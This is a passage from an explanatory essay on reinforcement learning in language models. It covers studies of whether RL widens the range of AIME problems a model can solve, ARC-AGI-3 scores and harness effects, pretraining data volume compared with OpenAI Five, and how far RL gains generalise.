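Zhang and colleagues studied how reinforcement learning changed Qwen3-4B. In their largest comparison, it raised the success rate on AIME problems from 10.3% to 19.8% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base and trained models both reached about 61%. The researchers then generated solutions with the base model, substituting the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but recovered 90.5% of the improvement in single-attempt success.

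Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at preset kinds of places lowered its success rate from 10% to 4.5%. Training had apparently taught the trained model when a check was useful.

The two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices therefore don't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but the experiment doesn't show that training created new ways of reasoning.

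Cai and colleagues tried to extend that range. They found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with GRPO. They did this three times. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ideas may have come from the stronger model's solutions, so this isn't evidence that rewards alone can supply them. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend a model's range.

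### Learning unfamiliar games

Maths problems resemble much of what a language model has read. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is closer to the tests in earlier sections. Its small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal by acting. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people can solve all of the games.

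Under the rule published at release, the benchmark scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needs by the number the agent needs and squaring the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, the agent gets 25% for that level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. An agent can therefore score low by using many more actions than a person to complete levels, as well as by failing to complete them. The rule counts actions but not the computation used to choose them, so it measures sample efficiency within a new game.

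At release, the best score was below 1%. The March version of the paper reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the April revision reported 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (24 July 2026) reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

The highest scores so far are GPT-6 Astra's from 3 September, reported in the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation uses the Standard harness, which doesn't depend on the provider, for like-for-like comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use OpenAI's features for managing the information it keeps from earlier in the game.

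Comparable scores therefore rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. The 62.7% and 99.9% results are from the same day, so the difference between them does not show further progress. It suggests that much of what Astra lacked with the Standard harness was a good way to keep track of what it had already found out. AdA's dependence on its type of memory, described in the previous section, is consistent with this.

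These results show that an agent can learn an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a person, but we can't tell from the score how much model-free reinforcement learning contributed, as opposed to pretraining, the harness and the computation used before each action.

### Counting the pretraining data

Ord estimates that GPT-4 was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person reading day and night would need about 57,000 years to read them all. That is longer than the 45,000 years of Dota that OpenAI Five played, and almost 5,000 times the 105,000 hours that a person has been awake by age 18.

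Whether to count this reading depends on the question. A developer who already has a pretrained model only needs to know how much new experience the next task requires, and on ARC-AGI-3 that can be very little. Someone comparing ways of learning from scratch has to count the pretraining too, which makes a language model look no more efficient than OpenAI Five. But a language model uses the same pretraining for thousands of tasks, while OpenAI Five's experience was useful only for Dota. Divided equally among 1,000 tasks, the 57,000 years of reading would come to 57 years per task.

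The definition of sample efficiency used so far excludes pretraining, because reading text isn't interaction with an environment. Text is also an unusual kind of experience, since much of it records what people have already worked out.

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years and suggests that developers have mainly widened and improved the data. The ARC-AGI-3 results can't settle this, because developers can train a model on many games of the same kind even though the foundation keeps the test games from the public. The model would then need fewer actions in a new game, much as agents trained on thousands of CoinRun levels did better on new levels.

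### Behaviour outside the training tasks

Ord expects reinforcement learning to make models very good at the tasks developers choose and to do little for other tasks. He points to DeepMind's Atari agents, where training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also describes the gains as narrow, but adds that pretraining may not generalise far either. On this view, a language model can handle so many situations because its training text already covered something similar.

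The experiments with very little data had mixed results. Wang and colleagues also tested their models on multiple-choice science questions. On the easier set, the base model scored 48.0%. Training on one geometry problem raised this to 55.8%, while training on 1,209 maths problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen maths problem also improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology. But the MATH500 results show that some of these gains may come from giving answers in a readable form.

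After about 1,860 rounds, the model trained on a single problem mixed its solution to that problem with meaningless text in several languages, but it still wrote normal solutions to new problems and scored 74% on MATH500. The agents in the altered Atari games showed the opposite pattern, playing well in the games they were trained on but failing when those games were changed.

Reinforcement learning may also leave a model with fewer alternatives when its usual approach fails. In 16 attempts at the same AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model began in 15.6 different ways on average, and the trained model in 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. This loss of variety resembles the behavior of the agent in Ghosh and colleagues' guessing game, which kept repeating a wrong label. It could explain why extra attempts help the trained model less than the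 base model, although Zhang and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

Unlike the HackAtari tests, none of these experiments changes a familiar game. ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly an agent learns new games, but an agent that explores a new game well could still rely on an old habit in a game that looks familiar but has changed.
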